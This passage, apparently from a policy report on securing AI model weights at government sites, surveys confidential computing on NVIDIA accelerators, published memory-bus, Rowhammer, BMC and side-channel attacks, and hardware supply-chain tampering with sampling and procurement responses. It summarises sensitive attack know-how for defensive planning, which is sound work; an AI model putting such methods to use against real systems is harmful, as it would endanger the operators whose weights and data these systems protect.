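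The choice is harder for the Navy's assistant for Secret documents, because the lab that trained the model may want to hold the key so that neither the Navy nor the cloud provider can copy the weights. But if the key server is at the lab, the Navy cannot restart its system when the connection fails, and someone who hacks the lab could switch the assistant off during a crisis. The Navy should insist on a key server inside the classified site. The lab would then have to trust the Navy's custody of the key or the TEE to protect the weights.

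NVIDIA's verification service is remote, so a site with no outside connection needs its own verifier. Staff have to carry in new approved values and lists of revoked certificates by hand. If they fall behind, the site will keep accepting versions that other sites have stopped using.

### One batch of weights on its way to the chip

The table shows the path of one gigabyte of weights through a server with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. One gigabyte is a thousandth of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example.

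| Stage | State of the weights |
|---|---|
| Disk | Encrypted |
| Ordinary server memory | Encrypted |
| Protected virtual machine on the CPU | Readable inside the CPU, encrypted in the memory modules |
| Shared buffer between CPU and GPU | Encrypted with a temporary key |
| GPU memory and computing cores | Readable |
| Links to other GPUs | Readable on Hopper in eight-GPU mode, encrypted on Blackwell |

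This path includes the CPU because NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs need one that can run a virtual machine hidden from the rest of the server. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls it SEV-SNP. The key server releases the key into that virtual machine, which decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU. The GPU then fetches them from a buffer that other software on the server can read but not decrypt.

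Each packet also carries an authentication tag, and both sides keep count of the packets. If an attacker changes a packet or resends an old one, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. This protects the weights from sabotage in transit as well as from theft.

On Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, NVIDIA removed encryption from the links between GPUs to improve performance. An agency that buys Hopper GPUs should therefore assume that someone who taps those links can read the weights.

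Only one component of NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing system, a driver module, is open source, so outsiders have trouble checking the rest. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs how the system works from scattered documents and experiments. The system encrypts the content of commands sent to the GPU but leaves some of the bookkeeping data around them unencrypted. This does not expose the weights directly, but it shows an attacker who controls the server where data is located.

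A different design would let the accelerator fetch the key itself. The CPU would then pass along only encrypted data, so the weights would be readable in one chip instead of two.

### The SL5 draft's demands

Thiergart and colleagues choose that design. They want the accelerator to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the whole server around it. The table compares their demands with NVIDIA's current and previous generations of accelerators. These demands are not binding on government sites.

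| SL5 draft | Blackwell | Vera Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key in hardware, attestation | Yes | Yes |
| Accelerator alone decides who can read its memory | No, relies on a protected CPU | Apparently still relies on the CPU |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Up to 8 GPUs | All 72 GPUs in a rack |
| Tamper protection for cores and memory | Excludes sophisticated physical attacks | Not stated publicly |
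| Accelerator runs only signed code | Firmware only; the CPU side has to check the rest | Not stated publicly |

Signing would need to cover the firmware and every kernel, or small program, that runs on the accelerator. Even then, a hacked server could export the weights by running approved kernels in an unintended order. For example, it could combine a kernel that copies data between memory regions with one that sends results out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find that current products have no defense against it.

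The SL5 draft also states that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, but NVIDIA's includes some. Nertney and Mandakolathur count "basic physical attacks" among the threats that confidential mode should stop, including devices that tap the server's memory or its connections to the GPU. They exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks and denial of service. But the server's memory belongs to the CPU, and Intel and AMD both exclude memory taps from what they protect against. The SL5 draft is therefore right in practice about the memory modules, despite NVIDIA's promise.

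Ascend-CC, a research design, shows that an accelerator can work without a trusted CPU. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order. The design is for Huawei's chips, which makes it less useful to American agencies.

On accelerators without such features, a cloud provider can attach the chip to a protected virtual machine and block all other access to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight" because data travels unencrypted between the CPU and the accelerator. VentureBeat presents AMD's Helios rack as the alternative to NVIDIA's for buyers who prefer open standards. Open standards make it easier to mix suppliers, but they do not by themselves remove the need to trust the CPU.

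### Whether Vera Rubin closes the gaps

NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA lists it as in full production. It encrypts traffic across the CPUs, the GPUs and all the links between GPUs in the rack, according to StorageReview (2026). This is an improvement for large models because a Blackwell site could protect at most eight GPUs as a group, which is enough to run a trillion-parameter model but far too few to train one.

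The improvement comes partly from the new CPU. Jake Roach of Tom's Hardware notes that Vera supports Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture, which its predecessor Grace did not. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that, according to NVIDIA, this feature makes a rack-sized TEE possible. So operators still seem to have to trust the CPU. NVIDIA now makes that CPU, which removes Intel and AMD from the chain of trust but makes a flaw or a stolen signing key at NVIDIA more damaging.

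It is harder to say how well Vera Rubin would resist an attacker with physical access. NVIDIA's announcements do not specify which physical attacks it should withstand. The GPU memory is in the same package as the chip, where a tap would be difficult to install. The Vera CPU's memory, as GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture* describes, is on removable modules, which were the weak point in the 2025 attacks. Vera uses a different type of memory from the systems in those attacks, and nobody seems to have published a test of it, so a buyer should ask NVIDIA how the CPU encrypts that memory before relying on it.

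The announcements also cover only a single rack. A training run may use hundreds of racks, and the network between them needs its own encryption to meet the SL5 draft's requirement.

### Taps on protected memory

Server CPUs encrypt what they write to their memory modules so that someone tapping the wires between them sees only scrambled data. In fall 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeated this protection with cheap equipment.

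All three exploit a shortcut that Intel and AMD take, called deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled result. An eavesdropper cannot decrypt the data but can recognize repetitions, which is sometimes enough to work out a secret. Intel's earlier protection for PCs did not have this weakness, but returning to it would not help AI users because it could cover only 512 megabytes of memory. The newer method covers up to a terabyte, about the size of the example model.

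Two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on older DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that they worked on Intel's third-generation Xeon servers. WireTap monitored memory traffic and recovered an attestation key using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Battering RAM used a circuit board costing about $50 that behaved normally while the machine started up and later redirected memory accesses. Battering RAM also worked against AMD's protection.

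*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) followed within weeks and worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers. The researchers put a tap between a memory module and the server, and they controlled the server's operating system. Their equipment, mostly secondhand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had estimated the price of such a setup at about $170,000. They extracted the key that certifies Intel's attestations from a fully updated machine with trusted status. With that key, they could sign a false report for a machine that had no protection. On AMD's latest servers, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, despite a feature meant to prevent such attacks.

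Chuang and colleagues' most relevant result is for NVIDIA GPUs. They ran a chatbot application without protection while passing the attestation checks. To do this, they presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own and combined it with a forged report from the CPU, without breaking the GPU's encryption. A key server that accepted such reports would send the attacker the 256-bit key that decrypts the weights file, so the attacker would not have to read a trillion weights off the memory wires.

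Neither AMD nor Intel is going to fix the servers already in use. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announces no plans for a fix because it considers physical attacks out of scope, as does Intel. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the encryption engine in current CPUs. An agency that buys these servers will remain vulnerable until it replaces them.

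### Attacks over the network or from shared chips

Other attacks need no physical access. In January 2026, researchers at the German center CISPA published StackWarp, an attack that let someone who controls an AMD server interfere with programs inside a protected virtual machine. They used it to recover a private encryption key, among other things. AMD had already released patches, but a sealed site has to bring them in and install them.

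Attackers can also corrupt data in the GPU's own memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighboring ones. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated this on a GPU for the first time and called their attack GPUHammer. They needed only permission to run their own code on the same GPU as the victim. They flipped eight bits on an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card, and a single well-placed flip cut an image recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

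Error correction stopped those flips but slowed AI work by up to 10%. The researchers got no flips on the A100, a data center GPU with a different type of memory. In 2026 the Toronto group's GPUBreach attack, again on workstation-type memory, used bit flips to gain control of the GPU's memory and then of the host computer. For a classified site with data center GPUs, dedicated hardware and signed code, this is a smaller risk than the memory taps. The risk would be greater in a building on an Army base where the Army shared accelerators with other customers.

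The baseboard management controllers (BMCs) are a more pressing problem. AMI's BMC software, which many server makers use, had a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) that let anyone who could reach the controller's management interface over the network skip the login. An attacker could then install malicious firmware, keep a server rebooting forever or permanently disable its motherboard. The security firm Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025 with the maximum severity score of 10 and confirmed it on several servers, including an HPE model built for eight NVIDIA GPUs. In June 2025 it became the first BMC flaw on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers were using.

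Firmware signing does not always stop an attacker who has administrator access to a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) from installing malicious firmware. In 2025, Binarly showed that such an attacker could bypass the signature check on certain Supermicro BMCs, in one case despite a hardware root of trust.

In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs block the BMC from any path to a user's data and give it only general health information. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the mode also disables the GPU's debugging port. An attacker in the BMC should therefore be unable to copy weights directly from the GPU. But the attacker could still cut power to a thousand servers without access to the weights, and confidential computing does not protect against denial of service. The attacker could also alter the server's startup firmware. Attestation should reveal the change, but the site would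 then have to choose between stopping work and running machines it can't trust.

### Electromagnetic and power signals

Someone with a probe close to a chip can learn about the model running on it from the chip's electromagnetic emissions or power use. The BarraCUDA attack recovered weights from NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras, by measuring their emissions. In 2024, researchers at North Carolina State University used a similar attack, TPUXtract, on Google's small Edge TPU. They identified the models' structure with 99.91% accuracy but did not recover the weights.

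These chips use a few watts and run small models, and the researchers could measure them undisturbed. A data center accelerator draws hundreds of times as much power and holds only a fraction of a large model. Nobody appears to have published an attack that steals a large language model's weights this way. Cryptographic keys are a more realistic target, especially since the chip uses them repeatedly.

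Encrypted memory can also leak model weights through patterns in how the encrypted data changes. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights from a trusted execution environment (TEE) by observing these changes. Doing this for a trillion-parameter model would be a far larger task.

An attacker can get some measurements without a probe, because servers report their own temperature and power use to the management system. NVIDIA turns off a GPU's detailed performance counters in confidential mode because they could reveal what the GPU is doing. A site should restrict who can see the remaining readings, since they could show when a training run starts or when analysts are unusually busy. That information is valuable to a foreign intelligence service before a conflict.

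### Physical attacks inside a guarded building

CPU makers have a reasonable argument for leaving physical attacks out of their threat models: their products are for data centers, where the operator controls who comes near the machines. Several of the systems that Chuang and colleagues broke were blockchain services that anyone could join with a computer at home. A military data center, by contrast, has armed guards, and its operator has no reason to attack its own servers.

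Relying on guards to prevent physical tampering assumes that the hardware arrived clean. Guards can't stop someone from fitting a tap at the factory or during shipping. A hall with 1,000 servers and 16 memory modules in each has 16,000 modules to inspect. Battering RAM shows that a startup check is not enough, because its circuit board passed the check and began the attack only afterward.

The protection of a trusted execution environment (TEE) also depends on no insider helping the attacker. Data centers make repairs every day, so a technician who opens a server and replaces a memory module attracts no attention. The equipment for TEE.fail was too bulky to leave in a rack unnoticed, and the attackers also needed control of the operating system. Those are real obstacles for a lone technician, but smaller ones for a state that can build a miniature version and recruit or hack an administrator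 too. Protection against people who already have access is a main reason to use a TEE, so it is a problem if that protection depends on those people being honest.

Guards also cannot stop a foreign agency from buying the same model of server, extracting its attestation key in its own laboratory and using the key to impersonate a trusted machine. If the site's key server is reachable and accepts any genuine chip, the agency can then obtain the key to the model weights without coming near the building. Chuang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of individual CPUs in known locations and having the key server refuse all others. This is easy at a sealed site because its operators know every machine they own. They should record each machine's identity on arrival and remove it from the list as soon as the machine leaves the building.

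The manufacturers' argument holds if the hardware is clean, the list of approved machines is short and there is no insider. An agency planning for SL5 cannot assume there is no insider, and it can only partly verify the hardware.

### Choices for an operator today

An agency that needs an AI system can wait for better chips, make up for the weaknesses of current chips with strict custody and isolation, or allow only verified code to run.

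| Choice | What it improves | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for better chips | Could remove the CPU from the chain and add tamper protection | Everything, until the chips arrive | Years without the system |
| Custody and isolation | Makes it hard to reach the hardware or get data out | Insiders and hardware altered before delivery | More guards and inspectors, slower repairs |
| Verified code only | Stops a hacked server from misusing the accelerator | Memory taps, flaws in firmware | Slow changes, little room for research |

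Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for their target of 2028 or 2029. Chip designers have to include security features before they send the final design to the factory, and Vera Rubin is already in production, so any change now has to go into a later generation. If the agency waited for such chips, its staff would probably use less secure systems in the meantime.

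Restricting the code is the most attractive option for a site that only runs finished models. Engineers can combine many small steps into one large program, called a fused kernel, and verify that it cannot send out the weights. A hacked server could start or stop the program but could not rearrange its steps. The site would not need the chip maker's help, although its own engineers would have more work for each new model. RAND's sealed inference center already has fixed software, so it would lose little flexibility. Training is harder to restrict this way, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether it can be done.

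The Navy's site could combine verified code with custody. It should use accelerators that nobody else shares and turn on confidential mode, which still stops many network attacks even though TEE.fail has weakened it. In NVIDIA's own tests, the mode reduced output by only 1.0% to 7.5% on eight Blackwell-generation GPUs running a model with 397 billion parameters. The results do not include the delay before the first word of an answer, which an officer would notice most.

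The intelligence agency that wants to train a model will have to rely more on custody. Vera Rubin's encrypted racks would help, but the agency should plan as if an attacker could read anything inside a server, and depend on the weight enclave and its cap on outbound data to keep the weights from leaving.

Both sites should put the BMCs on a physically separate network, reachable only from a few guarded workstations, and switch off any BMC functions they do not need. An air gap keeps outsiders from exploiting a flaw like CVE-2024-54085, but it does not stop an intruder who is already inside. Updates reach a sealed site late, so the separate network has to protect the BMCs until they arrive.

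Thiergart and colleagues propose that the buyer test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The testers would try to read protected memory from the server, check that attestation produces valid proofs, and try to load unsigned firmware to confirm that the chip rejects it. These tests can catch a missing feature or a wrong setting, but they are unlikely to catch a chip that someone has altered to pass them.

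## Checking the supply chain

An AI server passes through many companies in several countries before it reaches a classified site, and an attacker who wants to alter it needs access to only one of them.

How hard a change is to find depends on where in the supply chain the attacker makes it. A change to a chip's design is in every copy, so examining one chip could reveal it, but the inspector would have to recognize it among billions of transistors. A spy who opens a crate on its way to the site can alter only a few servers. An expert who examined one of them might well notice the change, but would first have to pick that server out of thousands.

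### From the design file to the loading dock

| Step | Who could tamper | What it would take | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | An employee, or a supplier of design software or ready-made circuits | Access to the unfinished design files | Review by a separate team |
| Fabrication | A foundry employee, or someone who intercepts the files | Altering the files without disrupting production | Comparing images of finished chips with the design |
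| Packaging | A worker at the plant that joins chips and memory | Adding or replacing a chip inside the package | X-rays, electrical tests |
| Board assembly | The contract manufacturer or a parts supplier | An extra part or changed wiring | X-rays, comparison with a trusted board |
| Firmware | Someone with access to the code or the signing key | A stolen key, or a change before signing | Signatures and attestation |
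| Server integration | The company that builds the racks | Swapping a card, cable or memory module | Comparison with the factory's parts list |
| Shipping | A courier, customs officer or intelligence service | A few hours alone with the crate | Seals, guards, inspection on arrival |

The NIST white paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) sets no requirements, but it rates the threat from combinations of corrupt insiders on a scale from 0 to 10. In its example, the insiders insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip or board during design or manufacture. A designer, a manufacturer and an integrator (who combines circuits from several companies into one design) score 10 working together. The score drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These numbers rank the threats but don't measure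 how much worse one is than another.

Designers rank highest because they know the chip well enough to hide a Trojan behind an input that almost never occurs, so ordinary tests don't set it off. Rekhi and colleagues also call testing a critical stage, because a corrupt tester could let altered chips through.

An air gap only partly protects against this kind of Trojan. The attacker cannot send the Trojan a command over the internet, but the trigger could arrive in training data or in a document that an analyst uploads.

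### Dependence on Taiwan and China

Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on the Taiwanese foundry TSMC for their leading accelerators. TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to the market researcher TrendForce, and most estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips are around 90%. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell chips from a factory in Arizona, but the wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The fast memory beside each chip comes mostly from South Korea.

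For an American agency, the main risk of relying on Taiwan is losing supply. TSMC has strong commercial reasons to keep its production free of tampering, but a war or blockade could stop deliveries of new accelerators and replacements for years.

Dependence on China is greater for the equipment around the chips, such as the optical modules that turn electrical signals into light for fiber cables. The largest supplier of these modules is the Chinese company Innolight, and most of the top ten in the market researcher LightCounting's ranking for 2024 were Chinese. A large cluster can need hundreds of thousands of modules. Each one carries all the traffic on its cable and has a small processor with its own firmware.

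Data centers also use banks of batteries to bridge power cuts. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that China made more than three-quarters of the batteries sold worldwide. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected imports to make up about 80% of the American supply of power transformers that year, though many come from allies such as South Korea. There seem to be no comparable public figures for pumps, cold plates and other cooling parts.

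IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that drew on 21 experts, lists tampering with cables, cooling and power systems among the attacks that defenders neglect. IAPS wants Western governments to find out which data center parts come from China and move that production to countries they trust more, though it adds that products made elsewhere may also be vulnerable. Moving a factory also does little for security if it keeps buying its controllers and firmware from the same suppliers.

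### What states have already done

In the best documented case, the CIA and its West German counterpart secretly acquired Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970 and rigged its products so that they could read customers' messages. The company sold to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Daily Herald. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Swiss intelligence had known of the CIA's role since 1993, Swissinfo reported. The inquiry also held the Swiss government partly responsible, according to SecurityWeek.

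Guarding their shipments would not have protected Crypto AG's customers, because the company's owners had the machines rigged before they left the factory. Buying from a neutral country did not protect them either.

Attackers can intercept equipment in transit and tamper with it, a practice called interdiction. NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINTs Hardest Targets*, an internal report from 2010 that later leaked, describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed implants called beacons, then repacked the equipment and sent it on to the buyer. NSA considered these operations some of its most productive because they put access points into well-protected networks in advance.

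ITPro's *NSA intercepted international shipments of computer hardware* quotes a case where a beacon first made contact after several months. A site that closely watched new servers for only their first few weeks would have missed it. Peter Maass' *Core Secrets* describes other NSA documents suggesting that undercover agents may also tamper with equipment in the field. Customers had little chance of checking their own equipment after the leak. According to Cisco's *Customer Recommendations*, the report gave no details about specific Cisco products or how the implants worked.

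In September 2024, thousands of pagers used by Hezbollah members exploded in Lebanon, followed the next day by handheld radios. The attacks killed dozens of people and injured thousands. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later acknowledged approving the pager operation. The pagers carried a Taiwanese brand name licensed to a company in Hungary, and their batteries contained the explosives. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put pagers through airport scanners and found nothing suspicious. The case is strong evidence that a state can set up a false supplier and prepare for the buyer's inspection, though hiding explosives in a battery is very different from hiding a circuit in a processor.

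The evidence about server boards is much weaker. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on motherboards made for the American server company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and investigators hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a follow-up in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. Such an attack is technically plausible, but this case is unconfirmed.

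Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese solar inverters and batteries. Its two sources did not name the manufacturers, and Reuters could not determine how many devices the experts had examined. Manufacturers sometimes add radios for remote maintenance, so the devices may have been innocent but poorly documented. Their purpose matters less at a sealed site, where even an innocent radio is a connection the designers did not plan for.

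There seems to be no confirmed public case of a state altering an advanced processor at a foundry. That may be because such tampering is difficult, because nobody can detect it, or because easier methods have been good enough.

### China's suspicion of American chips

China has the same worry about American hardware. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator designed to comply with US export rules. According to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), officials asked Nvidia to explain possible backdoors and provide supporting evidence. Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* that the regulator cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia had the technology to locate its chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors for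 remote access or control.

The regulator also pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. A bill from May 2025 would require advanced chips to have a mechanism for detecting smuggling. This would help enforce export controls, but the buyer would own a chip with a function that serves a foreign government. An American agency should ask its own suppliers whether their chips can be tracked or shut down remotely, since an attacker who took over a manufacturer's system for doing so could use it against any customer whose chips the system can reach.

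In the fall of 2025, Beijing told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to two sources in a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The sources did not know whether the order covered the whole country.

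*China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on a wider plan, still a draft in June 2026, to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centers. At least 80% of the core technology would come from Chinese suppliers.

These measures also help Chinese chipmakers that have struggled to compete with Nvidia, so they are not evidence of a backdoor. A strict ban on foreign parts can also leave a country short of chips. China's leading foundries cannot make enough advanced ones, so Free Malaysia Today warns that the order may widen the American lead in computing power.

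### Comparing a chip with its design

Chip designers assemble most circuits from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each do a simple logical operation. An attacker at a foundry could replace a few cells with different ones. To test whether an inspector would notice, Puschner, Kison and colleagues took electron microscope images of four real chips and compared every cell with the design files (*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, 2023).

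In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, researchers searched for mismatches between chips and their design files. They could not alter finished chips, so one of them changed the design files in 40 places without telling the others where. The others found 37 of the changes, including all of those on the chips with feature sizes of 90, 65 and 40 nanometers. The three they missed were on the 28-nanometer chip, where a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

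The method also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million cells. That is manageable on a small chip, but a large accelerator might have 5 billion cells. At the same rate, the method would raise almost 1.7 million false alarms, which inspectors would have to check by hand.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same images to test whether better microscopes would have solved the problem. They averaged many images of each cell to remove the noise, then compared cells by the positions of their vias, the small vertical connections visible from the back of the chip. On the 28-nanometer chip, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical via patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometer chips had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometer chip had some pairs with very similar patterns. Most of the similar pairs consisted of a cell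 and its logical opposite.

Identical patterns look the same in this kind of image, even at higher resolution. To show how an attacker could exploit this, the researchers swapped two such cells in the 28-nanometer layout of a small open-source processor, which would have made it treat all software as having the highest privileges. They did not manufacture the altered processor, and anyone who tested its access controls would soon notice the problem. A Trojan that stayed inactive until a rare trigger would need many more changes, which would give inspectors more to find.

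The result complicates the NIST ranking because swapping one cell for a lookalike adds no hardware. Rekhi and colleagues put manufacturers below designers partly because manufacturers have to add hardware to insert a Trojan, which makes the Trojan easier to spot.

Dorschel and colleagues also offer two improvements. Their detection method found all 40 of the 2023 changes but raised many more false alarms on the 65-nanometer chip. Designers can also avoid the confusing cells. Excluding nine types from the 28-nanometer design increased its area, delay and power use by less than 0.05% each. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belongs in the design. Only the chip's designer can take this precaution, so an agency would have to persuade Nvidia or Google to adopt it years before delivery.

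When the budget is limited, the researchers suggest starting with strict control of the design files, then avoiding lookalike cells and running electrical tests. They put imaging after these steps because it costs much more.

### Inspection at the size of an accelerator

Current accelerators are made with what the industry calls 4- or 3-nanometer processes. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to distinguish at smaller sizes, though they based this on only one 28-nanometer chip. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on a chip as advanced as an accelerator. The newest processes also move power wiring to the back of the chip, where it would block the view that both studies used.

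Inspectors can use X-rays to see inside a chip without removing its layers. In 2024 researchers imaged a commercial chip made with a 7-nanometer process at a resolution of 4 nanometers, a record according to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. But they needed a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, and they imaged only a piece less than 5 micrometers wide, cut out of the chip. At their speed of 14,000 resolution elements per second, imaging a whole AI accelerator of 800 square millimeters to a depth of 5 micrometers would take more than 100,000 years. A related technique can image flat chips without cutting out a sample, but its resolution was only about 19 nanometers. For now, X-rays could help check a few suspicious spots.

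Inspectors also need something to compare the chip with. Puschner and colleagues had the original design files and assumed they were clean. A government buyer normally doesn't have the files and couldn't be sure they were clean, since the strongest attacker in the NIST ranking is a designer. Without the files, inspectors can compare chips from different batches, which could expose tampering with a single batch but not a Trojan in every chip.

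### How many units to inspect

Removing a chip's layers to examine them under a microscope destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample this way. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes a cut-and-choose procedure, in which the buyer picks some units at random to destroy and uses the rest. The supplier must not be able to predict which units the buyer will pick.

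If someone has altered a share *p* of a very large delivery, the chance that *n* random inspections all miss the altered units is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of units are altered, an agency therefore needs 299 inspections to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The next table shows what happens if the attacker alters less than 1% of a delivery of 10,000 units.

| Altered units out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 inspections find one | Inspections needed for 95% |
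|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 294 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognize an altered unit. If they recognize only half of the altered units they inspect, they need 598 inspections to detect tampering that affects 1% of a large delivery.

At an assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator, destroying 299 from a delivery of 10,000 would cost about $9 million, or 3% of the purchase price. An agency could afford that, but it would mostly rule out large-scale tampering. A spy who intercepts a shipment has no reason to alter 100 servers if one is enough to steal a key.

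Sampling is best for catching changes made at the factory, because these affect many units. To catch changes made in transit, the site should check every unit with methods that do no damage, such as weighing it, photographing it and X-raying the board. Inspectors can spend more time on crates that arrived late, took an unexpected route or were out of sight for a while.

### Supplier rules and purchasing bans

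NIST's guide to supply chain risk, SP 800-161, turns these concerns into purchasing routines. Thiergart and colleagues rely on it for most of the supply chain section of their SL5 draft. An organization following the draft would list its suppliers, rate how critical each one is, and keep reassessing them against the same criteria. It would buy from approved manufacturers and write security terms into its contracts that also bind subcontractors. It would also investigate its suppliers' suppliers, down to the fourth and fifth level. Before first use and periodically afterward, it would inspect critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

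Neither document automatically binds national security systems, which have their own directive on supply chain risk, CNSSD 505. The intelligence agencies also have ICD 731. Whichever rules apply, an agency has little leverage over Nvidia, and a pump manufacturer may not know who wrote the firmware in its controller.

Companies also find it hard to trace individual chips. GlobalPlatform's *Semiconductor Supply Chain Traceability at NIST* (2026) reports on an April 2025 workshop attended mainly by chip and design software companies such as AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. The attendees made traceability their top goal, both for the following year and for 2028 or 2029. An agency therefore cannot expect a complete history of every part today.

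Purchasing bans are simpler and do bind federal buyers. Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act bars agencies from buying telecommunications equipment from Huawei, ZTE and several other Chinese companies. Starting in December 2027, section 5949 of the 2023 act will also bar them from buying certain products containing chips from the Chinese makers SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. The House proposal on parts for data centers on leased Army land would add another ban.

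A ban on suppliers from hostile countries removes an obvious route for attack, since a hostile government can order its own companies to cooperate, and it is fairly easy to enforce on paper. But it would not have blocked the rigged Crypto AG cipher machines, which came from Switzerland, or the explosive pagers sold to Hezbollah, which had a Taiwanese brand. A broad ban can also leave a site without optical modules or batteries until other suppliers expand.

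### Why trusted foundries do not make leading accelerators

The Pentagon started its Trusted Foundry program in 2004 to get chips from factories with vetted staff and controlled production. IBM, the first partner, later transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7-nanometer process because it saw too few customers to pay for it. Its most advanced chips are now several generations behind current accelerators.

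A new leading-edge chip factory costs $20 billion or more and has to run nearly full to earn that back. The Pentagon accounts for about 1% of world demand for chips, so its orders cannot keep one full. A foundry that serves the whole world also has little reason to restrict its staff and change its procedures for such a small customer.

Domestic commercial factories are a compromise. TSMC's Arizona plant is under American jurisdiction, which makes it easier to investigate staff and protect shipments, but its designs, machines and many of its processes come from elsewhere. In 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips in the United States for the military, under a program called Secure Enclave. The program could help with custom military chips, but moving a TSMC accelerator design to Intel would take a great deal of new engineering, because chip designers tailor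 an accelerator to one foundry's process.

Trusted foundries are still useful for small, simple chips on which the site's security depends, such as the circuits that count outgoing data, the controllers in encryption devices and the hardware that stores keys. These chips do not need the latest manufacturing process, and the larger features that older processes produce are easier to inspect. Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use the trusted foundry program only if they are working for the government, so a military site has an advantage over a private lab.

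### Comparing the responses

| Response | Where it helps most | What it misses | Use for accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted foundry | Tampering during fabrication | Bad designs, shipping | Only for supporting chips |
| Domestic fabrication | Foreign pressure, interrupted supply | Insiders, imported parts | Growing, packaging lags behind |
| Anonymous purchase | Attacks on one buyer's order | Changes in every unit | Hard for large orders |
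| Two unrelated suppliers | Flaws in one product | A foundry or part they share | Possible but expensive |
| Component inventory | Finding known bad parts | Parts that nobody recorded | Easy to start |
| Sealed shipping | Interdiction | Everything before the seal | Easy |
| Design that tolerates a bad part | Unknown tampering | Sabotage and outages, in part | Best for new sites |

An agency can buy cables or memory modules anonymously, but an order for 10,000 accelerators attracts attention. The agency could adapt the random selection that builders of overseas SCIFs use, and have a large cloud company pick racks at random from the company's normal deliveries. An attacker would then have to tamper with many racks to have a good chance of reaching the agency, so inspecting a sample would be more likely to reveal the tampering. The racks need guards from the moment they are selected.

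Adding a second supplier can lower or raise the risk of a leak, depending on how the site connects the products. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the other. If traffic passes through both suppliers' encryption devices in series, an attacker must compromise both to read it, and the chance of a leak falls to 1%. If the site instead loads the weights onto both suppliers' accelerators, either can leak them, and the chance rises to 19%. The second arrangement does protect against sabotage, because the site can run the same calculation on both accelerators and compare the answers, but this takes twice the computing power. It is also doubtful that the risks are independent when TSMC makes both suppliers' chips.

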